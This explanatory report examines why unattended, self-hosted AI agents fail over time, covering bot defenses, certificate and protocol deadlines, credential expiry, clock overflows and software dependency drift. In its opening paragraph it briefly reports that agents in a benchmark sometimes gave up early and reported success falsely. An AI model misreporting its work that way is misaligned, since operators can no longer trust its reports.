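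Smaller disturbances also reduce performance. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), interface noise lowered every agent's success rate, with relative drops of 14% to 43% among desktop and web agents. In *StressWeb* (2026), agents took the same action at least twice in a row in 58% of runs on unchanged sites, and in 96% of runs in the two settings that remapped the interface. Agents also sometimes gave up early and reported success. A redesign can therefore leave an abandoned agent repeatedly clicking a button that no longer works, or reporting that it has finished a job when it hasn't.

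A redesign is more likely to lower the success rate of an agent that reads the page afresh on each visit than to stop the agent from working. But the agent needs its model every time, so it will fail when the model is retired unless the provider redirects its requests or it has a fallback. Model retirement doesn't affect a script with fixed selectors and no model.

### How bot defenses stop an agent

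Website operators restrict automated visitors to save capacity, prevent fraud or protect content they want to sell. These restrictions can stop an agent without targeting it specifically.

| Defense | What the agent receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A puzzle or an automatic browser check instead of the page | The agent may treat the challenge as the page's content |
| Block page | A 403 error, or a notice that arrives as a normal page | An error in the first case, often a silent failure in the second |
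| Rate limit | A 429 error after too many requests | Usually temporary, but it recurs if the schedule exceeds the limit |
| Login check | A request for a code sent to the operator's phone or email | The agent stays locked out because nobody enters the code |

A single login check, which an operator could complete in a minute, can permanently end an abandoned agent's access to an account. The site may require one after changing its security rules, even if the agent has behaved well until then.

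### How often a successful response has no content

Many programs assume that a 200 status code means they have the page. Zhang tested that assumption on 10,307 addresses between October 19 and 21, 2026. Of these, 7,293 led to real pages and came from links from sites of varying popularity and sources cited in expert-checked answers. Zhang made up the other 3,014 at random, two on each of 1,507 sites, to see how the sites responded to requests for pages that don't exist.

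A simple program tried to download the page at each address, and a full browser opened all the real pages and half of the made-up ones. Neither tried to solve or get past a challenge. A language model sorted the successful responses into types, such as real content, a block page or an empty page frame. Zhang also counted a response as unusable if it contained less than half of the sentences and figures that the browser showed.

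Sites refused the simple program with a 401, 403 or 429 error on 21.5% of the real pages and returned a 200 response for 60.2%. The rest were mostly dead, unreachable or closed to bots under the site's own rules. Because 20.9% of the 200 responses lacked the page's main content, the program got usable content from only about 48% of the pages.

The 20.9% is probably somewhat too high. When a second language model reviewed a sample, the estimate for that sample fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. The same correction would lower the overall figure to about 16%. All requests also came from one place in one week, and sites treat visitors differently. Zhang cites a study by Gundelach and colleagues which found that 7% to 15% of the 10,000 most popular sites refused access, depending on the browser, whereas the simple program was refused on 17% of pages in that group.

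On popular sites, the most common unusable response was a page with menus but no article or product. The content loads only after the page's JavaScript runs, and a simple download doesn't run it. An old script can therefore stop getting content from a site that doesn't block bots, because the owner rebuilt it this way.

Of the sites that answered requests for made-up addresses, 13.1% returned a 200 response, known as a soft 404, for a page that had never existed. If one of these sites deletes a page, the agent may receive the home page or a "not found" notice and treat it as the article. Link-rot studies that rely on error codes miss these cases. Among the cited sources, 11.8% were dead by status code alone, but the figure rose to 16.0% when Zhang included error pages, substitutes and parked domains that returned 200.

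The same mistake nearly quadrupled the apparent rate of content drift. For each source, a language model checked whether the current page still supported the claim for which somebody had cited it in 2023. There were 1,254 cases in which the old page had supported the claim and the address still returned 200. In 274 of them (21.9%), the current response no longer did. But 217 of the 274 responses were not the real page:

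- 96 were error pages, substitutes or parked domains.
- 73 were block pages or challenges.
- 48 were empty frames or incomplete pages.

After Zhang removed all unusable responses, the page had changed in only 57 of the remaining 981 cases (5.8%). An investigator can wrongly conclude from an agent's odd summaries that a site has rewritten its articles, when it has stopped serving them to the agent. Response length is a good first check if the log records it. In the reviewed sample, a simple test for short text caught 76% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged 7% of the good ones.

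### Default blocking of AI crawlers

An agent can also lose access to a site when a company that handles the site's traffic changes its settings. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and screens traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect pages for AI companies) by default on new customers' sites. A year later, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate controls for search, agent and training bots, and a way to protect pages that carry advertising.

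Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, reported that Cloudflare would block training bots from ad-supported pages by default from September 15. Lacsina, in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, covered the rules on the day they took effect. The default targets companies that collect text to train models, so it may not stop an abandoned agent that reads a few pages an hour. But site owners can now block agents as a separate category, and it is hard to predict how a site will classify a home-made script.

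An agent can also lose access without being blocked. Many programs read a site's robots.txt file, which lists what bots may visit, and stay away from pages it disallows. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Cloudflare feature that rewrites this file to match the site owner's settings. An agent that obeys the file could therefore stop reading a site the day after the owner changes a setting.

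Agents that depend on search may be affected indirectly. In July, Southern warned in *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (2026) that sites that refused to let their content be used for AI training might also block Google's crawler, and pages that Google can't read may disappear from its results. In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and remain in search, which should make this less likely.

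### Which sites an agent would lose first

Zhang's results differ widely between groups of pages. The last column combines the refusals, the unusable responses and all other failures.

| Pages | Refused | Successful responses without main content | Usable pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that sites list for language models | 6% | 10% | 82% |
| Popular sites that offer a plain-text version | 4% | 17% | 76% |
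| The 10,000 most popular sites | 17% | 26% | 51% |
| Sites ranked 10,001 to 100,000 | 19% | 21% | 52% |
| Sites ranked 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 15% | 16% | 59% |
| Sources cited in expert-checked answers | 26% | 23% | 40% |

The first group has an advantage because Zhang chose only links that had recently worked. Even so, it makes sense that sites publishing pages for machines would keep letting machines in. Among the cited sources, the document-sharing site Scribd and three scientific publishers' sites (MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer) accounted for 67% of the block pages and challenges that arrived as successful responses.

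An unattended agent would probably first lose access to sites that require a login, since one unanswered check is enough to lock it out. It would then lose commercial publishers and ad-funded news sites, which have the strongest reasons to restrict AI and whose network provider now makes this easy. Small sites and sites that invite automated readers should last longest. This order is a judgement based on the October snapshot and the new Cloudflare settings, since nobody has tracked a group of agents to see which sites they lose.

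An agent can fail suddenly or gradually, depending on how many sites it needs. One that books rooms through a single hotel's website stops working the day the hotel redesigns its form or adds a bot challenge. The hourly news agent reads several sites and would lose them one at a time. Its summaries would still appear every hour, but they would draw on fewer and fewer sources, and perhaps on a less representative selection.

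### Where no yearly failure rate exists

We have no trustworthy estimate of how often bot defenses shut out a working agent each year. To measure this, researchers would have to send the same requests from the same machine for a year or more and count the sites that stopped responding properly. Zhang's 21.5% is the share of pages that refused one program in one week, and many of those pages may have refused such programs for years. The yearly rate is also likely to jump when a large provider changes its defaults, so even a good measurement from 2025 might not apply in 2027.

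There is also no yearly rate for agents that read each page with a model. The studies above measure how much performance falls after a particular change, but not how often such changes happen on the sites that agents use. For fixed selectors on a popular home page, a half-life of about a year is a reasonable starting estimate, with a range from eight months to three and a half years. For other kinds of page, that estimate is little more than a guess. *Design of Automatically Adaptable Web Wrappers* (2011) called it impossible to establish when a data-extraction script will stop working.

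An analyst can at least tell whether an agent currently has access to a site by checking the responses in the agent's logs. Opening the site on an office laptop is a poor substitute, because the site may load for a person there but block requests from the agent's server.

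## Fixed dates in certificates, protocols, credentials and clocks

Some limits on how long an agent can work fall on known dates, unlike a site's decision to block it, which nobody can predict. Certificates and access keys expire, services stop accepting old protocols, and some clocks reach the latest time they can store. For an agent set up in 2026, the first of these dates is usually the expiry of something its operator created, such as a key or the agent's own certificate.

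### What a certificate does and who checks it

When the hourly news agent contacts its model provider, it first sets up an encrypted connection using TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind addresses that start with "https". The provider's server sends a certificate, which ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust, vouches for the certificate. The authority's root certificate signs an intermediate certificate, which signs the server's. The agent's software checks that this chain of signatures leads to a root on its own list, that the domain name matches, and that no certificate has expired.

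In this connection the agent is the client, the side that calls, and it needs no certificate of its own. The provider can replace its certificate every few weeks without affecting the agent, unless the agent's programmer "pinned" a particular certificate so that the software accepts no other. Without pinning, the main risk is that the client's list of roots can go out of date. Many Python programs carry a copy of Mozilla's list, and that copy stays the same after installation unless somebody updates it.

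Some agents are servers. An agent that waits for a chat service to notify it of each new message needs a public address and a valid certificate for that address. If the certificate expires, the chat service will normally refuse to deliver the notifications. The agent's process keeps running but receives no notifications, and its log may contain no errors. An investigator should therefore find out early whether anything connects to the agent from outside.

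### The move to 47-day certificates

The maximum life of a public certificate is shrinking. The security researcher Scott Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, lists the steps:

| Date of issue | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 to March 14, 2027 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 to March 14, 2029 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted this timetable in April 2025. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with votes from 25 authorities and from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, while five authorities abstained. Its sponsors argued that the details in a certificate become less reliable with age, that cancelling a bad certificate before it expires works poorly, and that short lifetimes make it easier to replace weak cryptography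 quickly.

The limit depends on the date of issue, so existing certificates keep their full term. If an operator installed a certificate by hand on December 1, 2026 and then disappeared, the certificate would expire by about June 19, 2027. One installed on March 15, 2029 would expire by the beginning of May.

Automatic renewal removes this limit for as long as it works. Every few weeks, a small program on the server requests a new certificate from the authority, shows that it controls the domain by publishing a file or a domain record, and installs the certificate. But the renewal program also runs unattended, and it can fail because the scheduler stops, a firewall rule changes, or the key it uses to edit domain records expires. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, switched off the first version of its renewal protocol in June 2021, and programs that supported only that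 version could no longer renew their certificates.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also mean that a broken renewal process does damage sooner. Under the old rules, a server could keep running for up to 398 days after its last successful renewal, but from 2029 it will have at most 47. Certificate authorities will also be able to reuse a check of who controls a domain for only 10 days, down from 398, so practically every renewal will need a new check.

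### The root that expired in September 2021

According to Helme's *Let's Encrypt root expiration post mortem*, root certificates typically last 20 to 25 years, so few major ones have expired. IdenTrust's DST Root CA X3 expired on September 30, 2021. Nearly every device already trusted that root when Let's Encrypt started, so Let's Encrypt relied on it while its own root, ISRG Root X1, gradually reached devices through software updates.

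| Client | Had the new root | After the expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Updated phones and computers | Yes | Worked |
| Macs before version 10.12.1, iPhones before iOS 10 | No | Failed |
| Android before version 7.1.1 | No | Worked |
| Programs using OpenSSL 1.0.2 | Often | Often failed |

The old Apple devices failed because they had never received the replacement root, as Eclectic Light's *El Capitan and older Mac OS X* (2021) explained shortly beforehand. Old Android phones hadn't received it either, but Android deliberately ignores the expiry dates of the roots it trusts. Let's Encrypt used this, as Aas and Gable (2020) describe in *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates*, by having IdenTrust sign the new root with the old one for a period that ran past the old root's expiry. Websites could then send a chain from their certificate through an intermediate to ISRG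 Root X1, and from there to DST Root CA X3. An updated client stopped at the new root, while an old Android phone went on to the expired one and accepted it. The extra signature expired in 2024.

The same chain broke many programs that used version 1.0.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. OpenSSL (2021) explained that this version always preferred the chain the server sent, so it could follow that chain to the expired root and report an error even if the new root was on its list. One simple remedy was to delete the expired root from the list, but someone had to do it. According to Let's Encrypt's *DST Root CA X3 Expiration (September 2021)*, OpenSSL 1.1.0 and later did not have the problem. PortSwigger's *Back on the chain gang* reports that version 1.0.2, obsolete since December 2019, caused most of the logged problems. Software could therefore fail less than two years after its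 makers stopped supporting it, even if it had the new root.

Other failures had begun the evening before, when an older Let's Encrypt intermediate expired. Many servers had automatically renewed their own certificates but were still sending the old intermediate with them. Even current iPhones and Macs rejected the combination, so many visitors could not reach these servers. Microsoft's web server IIS apparently kept using the old intermediate until somebody restarted it. Helme could not explain why other servers did the same.

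Large companies had trouble too. Google Cloud's monitoring service reported working sites as down, and Microsoft's Azure Application Gateway could not connect to servers with Let's Encrypt certificates. Many companies restored their services quickly, according to SecurityWeek, but devices that no longer received updates could keep having problems.

An agent set up today has more time, because most of the roots on its list expire in the 2030s or later. ISRG Root X1, for example, expires in June 2035. Connections could fail earlier if an authority moves to a new root that isn't on the agent's list, although authorities usually prevent this for several years by having an older root sign the new one.

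### How services retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1

Client and server also have to share a version of TLS. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 date from 1999 and 2006, and version 1.2 replaced them in 2008. The main browsers began blocking the old versions in 2020, and the Internet Engineering Task Force deprecated them in March 2021. Amazon Web Services finished removing them from its APIs in early 2024. So browsers supported the old versions for about 12 years after their replacement appeared, and some of Amazon's APIs supported them for more than 15.

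A few services still accept TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Alaa reports in *Mailgun SMTP Drops TLS 1.0 and 1.1 on 1 March 2027* that the email service Mailgun will reject them from that date, and messages sent that way will not go out. This should affect hardly any AI agents, since the software used to build them is much newer than TLS 1.2. It could affect an old mail program or office device that an agent uses to send its reports.

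Services can also remove individual ciphers, the encryption methods within a TLS version. Firerun's *Supabase Drops Four TLS 1.2 Ciphers on Its APIs* (2026) reports that Supabase, which hosts databases for apps, planned to drop four ciphers no earlier than November 10. Fewer than 0.0001% of connections had used them in the previous 30 days, which suggests that a cipher may have to become very rare before a company is willing to drop it.

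TLS 1.3 came out in 2018. If services took as long to drop version 1.2 as they did to drop its predecessors, they would drop it between about 2030 and 2034. Newly found weaknesses or concern about quantum computers could bring that date forward. Most current agents support both versions, so the change would probably not stop them.

### The switch to post-quantum encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that most TLS connections depend on. Post-quantum methods use different mathematics to prevent this. Connections use public-key cryptography both to agree on a secret key and to prove the server's identity, and services are upgrading the two uses separately. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare now use post-quantum key agreement but still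 rely on older certificates.

The upgrade became more urgent this week. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that on December 2 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch and to move to TLS 1.3. Cloudflare (2026) then brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

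Many abandoned agents depend on one of these two companies continuing to accept older clients, and none of the announcements gives a date for refusing them. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) but set no cut-off. The closest thing to a deadline is December 14, when the testing service How's My SSL? will start rating clients without post-quantum key agreement as "Bad", according to its *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026). The rating won't stop those clients from connecting anywhere.

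A server can offer the new methods and still accept the old ones. The client lists the methods it supports, and the server picks one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it chooses post-quantum methods for clients that support them and older methods for the rest. In April, Cloudflare (2026) pointed out that a system is fully protected only once it turns the old methods off, but that web servers can't do this while some clients need them. Going by Cloudflare's 73%, a service that refused older clients today might lose more than a quarter of its human visitors, though the share among automated clients could be different. A major model provider therefore seems unlikely to refuse older clients in general before the end of 2027. This judgement is less firm than it would have been a month ago, because the companies have not disclosed which algorithms are weak.

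An investigator can check an agent's OpenSSL version to judge whether it would keep working after such a refusal. OpenSSL added post-quantum key agreement in version 3.5, released in April 2025, so an agent that relies on an older version probably lacks it. Even version 3.5 may not be enough if a service later accepts only clients that can check the new kind of certificate Cloudflare and Chrome are preparing.

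The switch could also harm an agent while servers still accept older clients. Google plans to turn on post-quantum key agreement by default for its Application and Network Proxy Load Balancers in October 2026, and to remove customers' option to defer it in October 2027, according to *Announcing quantum-safe key exchange for Application & Network Proxy Load Balancers*. Google expects little disruption, but warns that some faulty clients and network devices may fail to handle the new method or its larger messages. Cloudflare also recommends replacing passwords and access tokens that the old encryption may have exposed. If a model provider required all its customers to do this, an abandoned agent would stop when its old key stopped working. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a requirement.

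Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome 164 and later will stop trusting certificate authorities' certificates that use a common type of key called P-256. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that about one in four unexpired certificates on the web comes from such an authority, and that nearly all of these will expire before the deadline. An agent that controls an up-to-date copy of Chrome may see a full-page warning on a site that has not replaced its certificate. An agent's own web page could also be affected. A certificate installed by hand this month may be valid until June, but from March Chrome users could get a warning instead of the page.

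### API keys, access tokens and domain names

An API key may have no end date. OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes, announced on September 10 that customers could set an expiry date when they create a project key. Administrators can now also set a maximum lifetime, but it applies only to new keys, so an agent that already had a key without an expiry date can keep using it. Anyone with administrative access to the account can look up a key's expiry date in the expires_at field of its API record, which is null if the key doesn't expire. Mistral's *API key expiration policy* describes a similar arrangement. Customers can create keys that never expire unless an administrator has set a maximum lifetime. If that maximum is 90 days, a new key created without a date expires after 90 days.

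A key can also stop working when its owner leaves. OpenAI disables a user's key when an administrator removes that user from the project. Keys that belong to a service account, an identity for programs, don't depend on any one person. If the operator has left the company, the agent may stop when the IT department closes the operator's account, even if the key hasn't expired.

An agent that reads someone's mailbox or calendar typically has an access token that lasts about an hour and a refresh token that it uses to get new access tokens. The refresh token can last indefinitely, but the service may cancel it after a password change or a long period without use. Google's refresh tokens for mail and similar data last only seven days if the operator never moved the app out of "testing" status, which is a particular risk for hobby projects. An expired key or token normally produces a 401 error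 on every request, so the failure is easy to notice.

Domain names also expire. Owners register them for one to ten years at a time, and most registrars renew them automatically if the payment card works. An agent's own domain should survive if the bills are paid, but registrars also have to keep contact details accurate. If a reminder to the owner bounces because the mailbox no longer exists, the registrar must check the address again and may suspend the domain if nobody answers within 15 days.

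The domain of a service an agent calls can lapse too, and a stranger may then register it. The new owner can get a genuine certificate for the domain, so the agent's TLS check succeeds. The agent may then send the new owner its data, and possibly its password or key.

### Clocks that overflow

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A signed 32-bit count reaches its maximum, 2,147,483,647, at 03:14:07 UTC on January 19, 2038. One second later, an affected clock jumps to December 13, 1901. Every current certificate then seems to start in the future, so the agent can't open encrypted connections, and scheduled jobs may not run.

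Nearly all current servers store times as 64-bit numbers, which won't overflow in any relevant period. The risk is in older 32-bit devices, and in file formats and databases that still store times in 32 bits, even on modern machines. Some programs will fail years before the 32-bit overflow in January 2038 because they calculate future dates. A program that gives each record a ten-year expiry date could start to fail in January 2028.

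Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, had a related failure on January 1, 2022. Its malware scanner stored the date and time as a single number starting with the last two digits of the year. The numbers for 2021 fitted into a signed 32-bit integer, but 2201010001, for the first minute of 2022, was too large. The scanner crashed and mail piled up in queues until administrators applied a fix, which might never have been applied on an abandoned server.

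GPS satellites, which many time servers use to set their clocks, originally numbered the weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then started again. The count returned to zero on the night of April 6, 2019, and receivers that couldn't handle this reported dates in August 1999. The rollover knocked out a wireless network that New York City agencies used for traffic lights and other equipment. A few receivers fail on other dates because their makers moved the starting point of the count. The next general rollover is in November 2038. An ordinary agent is fairly safe from this, since its computer can compare several time servers and ignore one that is wrong by decades.

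More recently, on February 29, 2024, payment terminals at self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped working because their software couldn't process the leap day. Faults like this often disappear by themselves the next morning. An agent set up now could still be running on the next leap day, in 2028.

### Which dates matter for which agents

| Date | Who is affected | Loud or silent | Known in advance |
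|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of the agent's own certificate, at most 200 days after issue today | Agents that others connect to, if renewal is manual or broken | Loud for callers, often silent for the agent | Yes, anyone who connects can read it |
| Expiry of a key or token | Agents that use it | Loud | Usually, with access to the account |
| Closure of the operator's account | Agents whose key belongs to that account | Loud | Only by the organisation that closes it |
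| Expiry of a domain | The agent's callers, or the agent itself if it uses the domain | Loud, but silent if a stranger takes over the name | Often, from public records, though renewal may postpone it |
| March 1, 2027 | Programs that send mail through Mailgun with TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | Loud | Yes |
| March 15, 2027 | Agents that use an updated Chrome, and websites with an affected certificate | A warning page, which an agent may mistake for content | Yes |
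| First half of 2027 | Users of Anthropic and OpenAI, if the companies refuse older clients after their switch | Loud | The switch, yes; no refusal date exists |
| February 29, 2028 | Programs that handle leap days wrongly | Either | The date, but rarely the fault |
| June 2035 | Clients that still depend on ISRG Root X1 | Loud | Yes |
| January 19, 2038 | Systems and data formats with 32-bit times | Either | Yes, though some programs fail earlier |
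| November 2038 | GPS receivers that misread the week number | Often silent | Yes, though some receivers have other dates |

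## How software ages on a self-hosted agent

On a self-hosted machine, software dependencies break when a reinstall, a rebuild, a move to another machine or an automatic update replaces them, rather than by wearing out. To judge how long an agent's software will last, an investigator therefore has to find out which of these events can still happen with the operator gone. If none can, the agent may still fail because of outside changes, for example when a website it uses is redesigned or the machine's list of trusted root certificates becomes outdated.

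### Pinned and unpinned dependencies

An agent written in Python usually comes with a list of the libraries it needs, which an installer called pip downloads. Each line of the list can name a version or leave the choice open:

```
xgboost            # the newest version on the day of installation
xgboost==1.5.1     # always this version
```

Programmers call the first kind of dependency unpinned and the second pinned. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2026) describes a program from 2021 that used XGBoost, a library that learns to sort data into categories. The program numbered its categories 1 to 7, but newer versions of XGBoost require the numbering to start from 0, so the program now stops with an error.

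Suppose an agent sorts support emails into seven categories, numbered the same way, and trains a small XGBoost model each time it starts. It runs in a container, a package that holds a program, its libraries and the parts of the operating system it needs. The start-up script installs XGBoost without specifying a version. The agent works for two years without a restart or any change to its code. Then the server reboots after a power cut, and the hosting software creates a fresh container. The script installs the newest XGBoost, the training fails, and the agent can no longer sort emails.

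The same unpinned line would have done no harm on an ordinary server, because pip keeps whatever version of an unpinned library is already installed unless the command asks for an upgrade. The risk therefore depends on whether the agent starts from files already on the disk or from an empty environment.

Pinning a library's version doesn't fix the versions of the libraries it depends on. A lock file fixes those versions too by recording the exact version of every library, direct or indirect, usually with a checksum that reveals a changed download. Many projects instead accept a range of versions, such as 2.0 up to but not including 3.0. They rely on semantic versioning, a convention under which only a change in the first number may break older programs. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of 97 studies, concludes that the convention has systematically failed as a reason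 to trust an update.

Containers can also be pinned or not. Docker, the most popular container software, follows a recipe called a Dockerfile to build an image, a stored copy of the finished environment. The recipe starts from a base image, which may be specified by an alias such as `ubuntu:latest`, meaning the newest version of the Ubuntu operating system. *Shipwright* (2021) describes a recipe that starts from this alias and installs a package called `python-pip`. It worked up to Ubuntu 18.04, but later versions don't have the package, so the recipe now fails. An image that someone built from it in 2018 and kept would still start.

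### What happens when people rebuild old software

Researchers have been rerunning old scientific code for years, usually with little success. The largest study covered 1.4 million Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with text and results. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that only 4.90% gave their original results. A follow-up about two years later raised this to 15.04% by running the pieces of code in different orders. Many of these notebooks had probably never worked from top to bottom, so their failures are weak evidence of ageing. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) reran more than 9,000 scripts in the statistics language R, and 74% stopped with an error, which fell to 56% after an automatic clean-up of the code.

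Very old code can sometimes run again. In the Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge, scientists tried to rerun code at least ten years old from their own papers. Konrad Hinsen, who proposed the term "software collapse", organised the challenge with Nicolas Rougier. Rougier revived a program for the Apple II home computer that he had published in 1988.

Several 2026 studies give better figures for ordinary software. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, took container recipes that had all worked between July and October 2023 and retried them less than two years later. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) did the same with versions of Android apps from F-Droid, an open-source catalogue. Nourry and Higo (2026), in *RELAY*, tried to rebuild old versions of programs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source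 software for bugs. Jin and colleagues reran notebooks from the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, and *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) tested a small set of scientific notebooks.

| Sample | Succeeded | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,298 container recipes from 2023 | 72% | Mostly not broken down; a missing base image in only 43 cases |
| 18,904 Android app versions, 2018 onwards | 84% | Missing dependencies (about 76% of failures), missing source code (10%) |
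| 14,159 old builds from OSS-Fuzz | 30% | Build errors, missing downloads, faults in the test machinery |
| 12,106 Kaggle notebooks, 2016–2025 | 26% | Mostly errors that left no result file |
| 19 scientific notebooks | 2 notebooks | Missing data files (11 of 15 clear failures) |

The success rates differ so much partly because the tests were different. A Kaggle notebook had to come close to its original score, while an OSS-Fuzz build had to compile and then pass a check with the input that once crashed it. The Android apps had an advantage because the researchers chose versions that someone had already rebuilt exactly, and they also recreated the old build machines.

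The container and Android studies are the most useful for an abandoned agent because every item in them had definitely worked before. If 28% of container recipes fail in less than two years, the loss is at least 15% a year. The Android paper reports that the number of apps it could still rebuild halves going back five years, or about 13% a year. The agreement may be partly luck, since the samples are so different, but about 15% a year is a reasonable starting point for a recipe that nobody maintains.

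Better pinning reduces the loss. Malka and colleagues also rebuilt 121 official Docker recipes, which experts maintain, and 88% worked. The Nix system records every dependency exactly, and the Android paper cites rebuild rates above 99% for its packages, even those several years old. But pinning is hard to add afterwards. When Jin and colleagues gave each Kaggle notebook the library versions from its own time, the share that reproduced fell from 26% to 12%. They had to reconstruct the old environments from release dates because Kaggle no longer offers container images more than two years old.

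Even a successful rebuild can change what an agent does. Malka and colleagues could compare the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with the originals, and only 70 had the same version of every package. The rest might behave as before or differ in ways that produce no error.

Some failures go away without a repair. Nourry and Higo retried 2,451 failed builds, and 286 (11.7%) later worked with no changes. A container that keeps retrying after a failed start may recover by itself if the cause was a busy server or a dropped connection, but not if a library has changed permanently.

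### Why rebuild rates are not failure rates

These studies all measured whether software could be built or started again from its recipe, and none measured how long a running program would last. All 5,298 recipes in the container study once produced a working image. A machine that had kept its image could normally still start it, even if its recipe had since failed. Malka and colleagues likewise warn that sharing a Dockerfile is not equivalent to sharing a built image.

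The figure of 15% a year therefore applies only if something rebuilds the agent. If its machine rebuilds the container from the recipe at every restart, and restarts once after two years, the agent has a roughly 28% chance of not coming back. If the machine restarts every month, the total risk over two years is about the same, but any failure will come soon after the change that causes it. If the machine always starts from a stored image, it doesn't matter whether the recipe still works.

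If an incident responder copies an agent's code to a laboratory computer, installs its libraries and finds that the copy won't start, the original may still be working.

### From the prompt to the graphics chip

A self-hosted agent also needs the software that runs its model. When the agent sends a prompt, an inference program such as llama.cpp loads the weight file into memory if it isn't already there. The file begins with information the program needs to read the rest, such as the model's architecture and vocabulary. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates the response one token at a time. On a machine with an NVIDIA graphics chip, it usually runs these calculations through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, and the driver passes them to the chip.

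The file, its format, the program, the driver and the chip have to be compatible, and different groups maintain them. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in March, Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, called this chain fragile and thought it very likely that any given set-up was still subtly broken somewhere. He was talking about people trying to get new models to work with programming agents. An abandoned agent that has already worked for months has a compatible combination, which will stay compatible as long as nothing in it changes.

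### How llama.cpp changed its file format

The clearest example of a change in this chain came in August 2023, when llama.cpp switched from reading weight files in a group of formats known as GGML to a new format, GGUF. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the GGUF specification, GGML files didn't record which architecture a model had, and adding any new setting made older files unreadable. GGUF stores settings as labelled entries, so developers can add new ones without breaking existing files.

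Gerganov warned in *GGUF* (2023) that existing GGML models would no longer be compatible with llama.cpp, and merged the change on August 21. Two days later, a user's new copy of llama.cpp could not load a Llama 2 model in the old format. According to *invalid magic number*, a thread on Hugging Face, the program reported the number 67676a74, the code for "ggjt", the last of the old formats. The user went back to an earlier version of llama.cpp, and the same file worked again.

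A machine with an old program and an old file was unaffected that day. A machine that automatically installed the newest llama.cpp could not load its model at the next start. The owner could fix this by restoring the earlier version, converting the file with a script from the project, or downloading a new copy of the model, but someone had to do it. Another program, KoboldCpp, is advertised as supporting all past GGML and GGUF models, so an agent that used it could have updated and still loaded its old file.

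GGUF has made such breaks rarer, but it hasn't ended them. Its second version used larger integers to count a file's contents, and its third added support for computers that store numbers in the opposite byte order. In November 2023, Gerganov merged *gguf : print error for GGUFv1 files*, which made llama.cpp report an error for files in the format's first version, which was then about ten weeks old. The developers have also removed support for several ways of compressing weights. In *llama.cpp error*, the user mgonzs13 reported that an update had made llama.cpp crash on a GGUF file until the file's publisher regenerated it.

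An older program can also fail to read a newer model file. In *Uses (version GGUF V2 (latest))*, AnotherZach described one that quit without an error when given a file in the second version of the GGUF format. An abandoned agent is less likely to have this problem, since nobody is there to give it a new model.

Willison (2026) reported in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that the team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The move makes llama.cpp more likely to keep receiving updates, which helps people who install them but doesn't affect a copy that is never updated.

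### When drivers and toolkits drop old chips

NVIDIA regularly ends support for its older chips, but the chips keep working. CUDA 13.0 can no longer build programs for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations of chips, which NVIDIA introduced between 2014 and 2017. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that programs built with earlier versions of CUDA will still run on any chip that the installed driver supports. The last drivers for these three generations belong to the 580 series, which NVIDIA will update until mid-2028. After that, the drivers will still work with these chips but will receive no more security fixes.

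The decision does affect other software, including libraries that an agent may reinstall. PyTorch, a library that many programs use to run models, has to follow what NVIDIA supports. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that a newer NVIDIA library PyTorch wanted to include had already dropped Volta. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* announced that the standard download would use CUDA 13.0 and that owners of the older chips would need a separate version from another address. An abandoned agent with a Pascal card and an unpinned PyTorch would get the standard version at its next rebuild. It would then either fail or, if its program allows, run the model on the main processor, perhaps so slowly that each task times out.

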